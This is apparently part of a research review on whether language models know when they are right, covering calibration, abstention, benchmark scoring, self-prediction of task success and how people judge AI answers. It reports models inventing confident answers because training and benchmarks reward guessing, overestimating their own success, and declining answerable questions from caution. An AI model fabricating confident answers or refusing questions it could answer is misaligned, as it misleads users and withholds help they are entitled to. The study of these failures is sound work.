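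To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers all of them. If the model declines enough low-confidence questions to bring its error rate down to 5%, it also loses 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more.

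If both error rates are shares of all questions, the simulated model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong in every 100 to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. About one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. Few companies would want to sell a model that declined most questions, which helps explain why their models answer when unsure.

The 52% comes from a simulation that copies a real model's calibration, not from a real model. Many of the AUROC values come from models as old as GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about late-2026 models.

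Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should also give the answers it is uncertain about, in wording that reflects how likely it is to answer differently if asked again. Users would still get the right answers among these and would be warned about many of the wrong ones. This would not help with errors that a model makes consistently. A model that hedged everything would also be no more useful than Model A.

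### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns it can learn from many examples, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The model still learns that a date follows "was born on", and for any one person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that after this stage a model will invent facts at a rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

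Later training should correct this, but it often rewards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure and can earn more reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Benchmarks have a similar effect, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p can expect this score if it answers:

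p − λ(1 − p)

The average score from answering is above zero only when p > λ/(1 + λ). If there is no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Even guessing a birthday at random gains 1/365 of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

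Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how this discourages developers from reducing errors. Four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered 4,326 factual questions twice. If a model judged its two answers inconsistent, it declined to give a final answer. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who adopted the method would fall in any ranking based on accuracy.

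The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is large. This can also prevent underestimates. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, had scored slightly below the older o4-mini because it often declined to answer. When the question stated the scoring rule, it became the more accurate of the two. Its lower score had come from caution, so treating that score as a measure of knowledge would have underestimated the model.

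Most of these researchers work or worked at OpenAI, whose models invent facts, so blaming benchmarks is convenient for the company. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, which is also compatible with what Yona and colleagues argue. The scoring rule determines how sure a model should be before it answers. How many right answers the model must give up to avoid each wrong one depends on how well it can tell them apart. Better scoring would make models more cautious but no better at recognising their errors.

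### Guessing and declining in current models

The table shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the penalty for an error. The figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* and LLMBase's *OpenAI language models hallucinate due to evaluation incentives research shows*. The two lower rows follow from the scores in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* and the hallucination rate given earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon. All numbers are per 100 questions and rounded.

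| Model and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, a program that declined every question would beat both. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, between Fable 5.1 and Carbon. Fable 5.1 beats Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. A penalty that low might suit a researcher collecting ideas to check, but it wouldn't suit a pharmacist.

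Carbon's results also give some reason to doubt that the best current models are as bad as the simulated one at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose Carbon would have got 68 questions right without the option to decline, the same number as Fable 5.1. Declining would then have avoided about 27 of 32 wrong answers and lost only 9 of 68 right ones. The simulated model avoided 20 of 25 wrong answers but lost more than half of its right ones. Carbon might know more than this assumes, in which case it withheld more right answers. Testing it on the same questions without the option to decline would show how many.

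### Predicting success before and during a task

A model that takes on a long task should be able to predict whether it will succeed, because a failed attempt can waste hours or do damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments to test whether models can do this.

Researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were less overconfident than its weaker ones, but the OpenAI and Meta models showed no such trend.

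In the next experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. If it accepted, it gained a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. It should therefore have accepted only when its chance of success was above 50%, as in the formula with λ = 1. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the model could fulfil half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. A model that could predict its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract on average, while one that accepted everything would earn nothing.

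The models differed in how much they learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 stayed about as confident as before and made almost no profit. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they got only slightly better at picking the right ones. After nine contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. The fault was in these estimates, since the models' decisions mostly made sense given what they predicted.

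The last experiment used 499 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every step, with up to 70 steps per bug. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each bug. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the task, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on bugs they went on to fix, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose gradually on bugs they failed to fix, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than when they started. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

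Some of that overconfidence may come from a flaw in the benchmark, whose tests reject correct fixes for some bugs. A model that fixes such a bug has good reason to become more confident, but the benchmark scores its fix as a failure. This flaw makes the size of the effect on long tasks uncertain, but it can't explain the overconfidence on the other two sets of tasks, where Barkan and colleagues used a different benchmark.

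The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year old by December 2026. For the two experiments with short tasks, the researchers had to switch off written reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. They didn't test people, but they cite a study of trivia and drawings in which models' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's or better, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model knows itself less well than people know themselves.

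### Training models to judge their own ability

Developers can train a model to better predict whether it can solve a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They scored the decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to questions the model can and can't solve. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct decision and penalised each wrong one, raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The model still solved the questions as well as it had before training.

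Other training methods damaged the ability that the model was learning to predict. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy the correct decisions without explanation, it kept only 13% of its original math performance.

Another version of the model, trained on explanations written by a stronger system, predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the questions and could in fact solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its predictions about individual questions were right, fewer than if it had predicted that it could solve every one. An evaluator who compared only the totals would miss these errors. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct predictions to 87.8%.

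Yang and colleagues counted a math question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so a correct "I can solve this" didn't guarantee that the first answer a user received would be right. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much the method would help a frontier model.

Asking models about something other than their confidence may also help. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, the effort the task required, their own ability and several other things from 1 to 10. Effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, where a high rating meant the answer was more likely to be wrong. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC about 8 to 10 points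 higher than confidence. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results, while a user would have to choose one in advance.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

Models can also hold correct information that doesn't appear in their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such information in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married, and collected 1,000 answers to each question, adding the correct answer if it was missing.

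"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. It compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with those from a simple classifier, trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the numbers inside the network. The classifier's scores showed about 40% more knowledge on average. This is a relative gain, so if the output probabilities ranked 50% of pairs correctly, the classifier would rank 70% correctly. The gain was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama.

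For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Asking again would not have helped, and a tester would have concluded that the model didn't know the answer.

The classifier had not seen these questions in training, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. But in those cases the right answer was also the only one the model had not written, and the classifier might have detected that difference rather than whether the answer was true. The overall gap is therefore better evidence of unstated knowledge than the 9% is.

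A similar gap appears when models have to recognise what a request requires. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained classifiers to read from four small models whether a request needed outside information, further processing or an action such as making a booking. The classifiers got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to sort the same requests in words. But the comparison favours the classifiers, because they learned from 1,600 labelled examples and the models saw only four in each prompt.

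Yona and colleagues doubt that better methods of reading the network will stop models from inventing facts. They point to studies in which classifiers trained to detect truth did poorly on new kinds of question, and in which models' internal signals indicated high confidence in false answers. Both sides can be right, because a model may contain some facts that it fails to state and, for other questions, contain nothing that distinguishes its wrong answer from the right one.

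### What a model's claims about itself are worth

A model's claim that it can do a task is less informative the more often the model makes that claim when it is false. Suppose a model can do 100 of 200 tasks, and answers "I can do this" for 95 of the tasks it can do and 85 of those it can't. It will succeed at 95 of the 180 tasks it claims it can do, or 53%, which is hardly better than the 50% a user could have assumed without asking. Of the 20 tasks it claims it can't do, it could have done 5, or 25%. An overconfident model's denials are more informative than its claims because it rarely denies that it can do a task.

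When a model says it can't do something, that is poor evidence of what it could do under better conditions. The denial may reflect caution that the developer trained into the model, or the model may have learned a fact that it fails to state. The denial may also be out of date, since people wrote most of the model's training text before the model existed, when they could only describe earlier systems. Having the model try the task, with the tools and reasoning budget it would have in real use, is a much better test than asking whether it can.

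The same is true of claims when someone can check the result. When nobody can, a user can ask the question several times in separate conversations and distrust the answer if it changes. The most useful number is how often the model has been right on similar questions when it expressed the same confidence, but the model doesn't supply that number.

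## How people judge an AI system from its answers

People usually have to judge a chatbot's answer from the text alone. This works fairly well when a person wrote the text, because someone who explains a subject fluently has usually studied it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that this connection doesn't hold for language models, because they can write fluently on so many subjects. They call the impression this creates of a humanlike mind "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The impression isn't always wrong, but it can be much stronger than the evidence for it, and knowing that a computer produced the text may not dispel it.

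### The gap between model confidence and human confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge answers from the text alone. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions.

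The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and asked it to explain the answer it chose. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence.

In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. In the second, the other 179 read explanations with added wording about how confident the model was. The "matched wording" rows below include only the cases where that wording matched the model's real confidence. Calibration error is measured in points, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

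| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUROC: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

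When given ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration was poor mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than people who didn't.

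The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included unusually many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who correctly believed that it was right about 85% of the time in general would have looked overconfident. But PaLM 2 did about equally well on the chosen questions and the full benchmark (50% and 51%), and people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2. The choice of questions also can't explain why people were worse than the models at spotting the errors, since both judged the same answers.

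### Longer explanations and honest wording

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

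Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. They also suggest that training on human ratings may reward long answers as well as confident ones.

People were also much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". The researchers used this to estimate what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the judgments where the explanation said "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, or "sure" when it was above 75%. People's judgments were better in these matched cases for all three models, as the table shows.

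No participant used a model that worded all its answers this way, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. But the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 20.3 points, both better than with ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't improve their accuracy because they still didn't know the right one. It would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask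 an expert.

A model would also have to express its confidence accurately without researchers choosing the words for it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most leading models, including GPT-5, did this poorly, but that carefully designed prompts made their wording about as informative as other measures of confidence.

### A test with a reasoning model

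GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are long obsolete, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The problems came from a difficult engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

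| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the reasoning seems to have helped them. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by four percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so that rise could easily be chance, and so could the seven-point fall when people saw both sides.

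The results do agree with the earlier study that people are bad at spotting errors they can't check. Participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they were shown. Even in the best groups, only 60% of judgments were correct, compared with 50% by chance. Participants who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers they saw with it, but judged only 56% of those answers correctly.

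### Generalising from one answer to others

People also use the answers they have seen to decide what else to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the way a person's belief that a model will get one question right depends on how it answered another. To measure it, they asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task.

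For most random pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change what participants expected of it on the other. They saw no connection between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic, for instance. When they did see a connection, it often misled them. After Llama 2 correctly worked out what share of extra income people spend, participants became more confident that it could evaluate an expression of small whole numbers, but it got the expression wrong. It also correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

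These are reasonable inferences about a person, who normally learns arithmetic before economics. Language models don't have to learn in that order, and their abilities can be much more uneven, as Claude Fable 5's results in coding and on visual puzzles showed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. People also expect models to make humanlike choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants' predictions of what GPT-4o would choose were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Many people also judge AI as a whole by a free version.

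A more capable model can be less reliable in practice if people overestimate what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask equally many questions about each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who knows the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers.

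To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's results:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability people give to its being right, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The researchers then rescaled the average so that perfect expectations would score 1. A person with this α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The same threshold applies when a model decides whether to answer or say "I don't know". To estimate b, the researchers trained a small language model on people's responses.

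GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, 0.569, when right and wrong answers mattered equally. It had the lowest, 0.379, when users needed to be 99% sure (α = 99). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4's last place may be due to chance, because the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions and the highest score at that threshold was 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. The score at α = 99 depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. That figure was nearly the same for every model, so GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes any easier to predict.

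### Distrust after a mistake

The same reasoning leads people to underestimate a model after a silly mistake. Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would revise their expectations about another question 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

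A wrong answer can reasonably change someone's opinion of an AI system more than a right answer does. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that a competent one would get 95% of easy questions right and an incompetent one 50%. One right answer to an easy question raises their belief that the chatbot is competent from 50% to 66%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 9%. This calculation assumes that a system that is good at hard questions rarely fails at easy ones. That is often false of language models, so a person who sees a model miscount the loops in a picture may wrongly conclude that it can't do mathematics.

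Well before chatbots became common, people distrusted algorithms that made mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than the model's.

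A label can have a similar effect. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice and told them that it came from a doctor, an AI system or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had been involved, and were less willing to follow it. The lower ratings can't have been due to the text, which was the same for everyone, though readers who can't check advice have some reason to care where it came from. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people making estimates often relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

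### Medical advice for the public

Even a model that knows the answer may not help someone who has to describe the problem and interpret the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

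When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations suggest that users and models both contributed to the errors. Users often left out important symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition more often than users included one in their final answers, but the models also suggested wrong conditions, so users had to choose among the suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

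Someone who knew only the 94.9% figure would greatly overestimate how much these chatbots helped the public, while someone who knew only the users' results would underestimate the models' medical knowledge. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

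People can also misjudge how much AI helps them in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers predicted how long each of the 246 tasks would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Most of those who used AI worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

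Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economics experts predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts predicting 38%.

The 95% confidence interval for the 19% figure runs from 2% to 39%, and even the low end is far from what the developers believed. Their predictions of which tasks would take longer were fairly accurate, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. They had also recorded the measured times themselves. But each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

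The slowdown doesn't show that the models were generally useless for programming. The developers were working on large projects they knew extremely well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers completed a simple, self-contained task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35%.

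METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) takes the data to suggest that newer models do speed developers up, but describes this kind of trial as no longer reliable.

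Without a good trial, researchers have to rely more on what people report. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Asked about the value of their work, respondents reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. AI can speed up building things that weren't worth building before, so a large gain in speed may produce a smaller gain in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

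Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the amount of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that AI coding tools at least doubled the output of the company's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer to finish.

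## Whether correct answers show knowledge and understanding

People can agree about all of a model's scores and still disagree about whether it knows or understands anything. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues describe, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The disagreement affects how people use models. Someone who takes correct answers as proof of humanlike understanding may trust a model with tasks it can't do, while someone who is sure that models understand nothing may never try them on tasks they can do.

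### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the words themselves, as marks or sounds, and meaning as the connection between those words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only form, so in their view no amount of it can teach a system meaning.

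In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person asks for help against a bear, the octopus can't give any because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

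Philosophers had made similar arguments long before. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book to answer Chinese questions in fluent Chinese. He concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

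Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that a word must be connected to the world to have meaning. Much of the meaning of "justice" or "prime number" comes from how it relates to other concepts, and a system can learn those relations from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny that each speaker has to make the connection personally. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that already uses the name for it. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the connection the same way.

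The idea that a word's use reveals its meaning is also old. Millière traces it to linguists of the 1950s such as Zellig Harris, who suggested that words found in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Word2Vec, a program from 2013, used this idea to turn each word into a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a list closest to the one for "queen".

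### What the argument predicts about tasks in text

Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, a model may still succeed at a task in which the question and the answer are both text. Whether a proof is valid depends on how its lines follow from one another, and whether a program works depends on what a computer does with the code. A system can get these right without connecting any word to the outside world. Computers have checked some of the proofs that models produced in 2026, and those proofs are valid whichever theory of meaning is correct.

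The octopus fails at the bear question partly because it has seen only the messages of two people, who presumably seldom discussed bears. A model trained on much of the public web has many descriptions of bears, and of people escaping from them, in its training text. How well the model can advise someone depends on how much of the world's structure shows up in text, which researchers can test.

Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people perceive colours. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a grid written out as text. The model could then use direction words that were not in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid. It could no longer do so when they scrambled the connection between words and directions, which suggests that it had relied on how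 the directions relate to one another.

Bender and Koller's argument gives a reason to expect errors where text contains no evidence of the answer. A model can't know what is on a user's desk, and it may not know things that everyone can see but nobody writes down. But many current models also learn from images and audio, so they don't fit the argument's premise that models are trained on form alone. An agent also gets some feedback about the word "delete" when it deletes a file and then fails to open it. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that most of this feedback reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. They know of no test of whether acting in the world changes how a model represents words.

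### Reliability, reasons and seeing how things fit together

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Freire and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models meet this definition. Goddu and colleagues argue that current models have no genuine beliefs and so don't know anything in the human sense. Yildirim and Paul credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts.

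*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes leaving beliefs aside and asking whether a model has adequate support for what it writes. By that standard, if a model writes "Your package arrives Tuesday" to a customer without access to the tracking data, the statement is unjustified even if the package arrives that day.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as adequate support for a belief. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, require only that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how, and a reliabilist would say they know who it is. If models can have beliefs, or something close enough, they could know a great deal in this sense.

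It is hard to decide which process to judge. An overall success rate is not very informative, because a model is usually much more reliable about capitals than about obscure birthdays. Reliability can even depend on the wording of the answer. "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely piece of text, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the probability of the answer still affects them.

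Other philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they can give good reasons for it. Models produce reasons easily, but they do so for wrong answers as well as right ones, and the reasons they write may not be what led them to the answer. Another way to apply this account is to check whether a model's confidence responds to evidence as it should. Bayes' rule gives the confidence a rational thinker should have in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

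P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If evidence E is irrelevant to a hypothesis H, it is just as likely when H is true as in general. P(E | H) then equals P(E), so E shouldn't change a thinker's confidence in H. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how language models respond to evidence. The models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, as they should be, but irrelevant evidence lowered both their confidence and their accuracy, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. So they used evidence, but not as a fully rational thinker would.

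Understanding seems to require more than knowing separate facts. On one common account, a person understands a subject when they grasp how its parts fit together and can work out one thing from another. Berglund and colleagues found a failure of this kind, which they called the reversal curse. A model could often name a celebrity's parent but couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. Models easily reversed the relation when the information was in the prompt, but often couldn't do so with facts they had learned during training. A yes-or-no answer about whether models "understand" parenthood would hide this difference, which is what users most need to know.

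### Potemkin understanding

Exams work on people because people's misunderstandings follow patterns. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams designed for people are valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

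They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 to each piece of text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have in practice. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which this holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets every keystone question about a concept right must have the correct interpretation of it. A model that gets them all right but still has the wrong interpretation has potemkin understanding. The name comes from the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of facades. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

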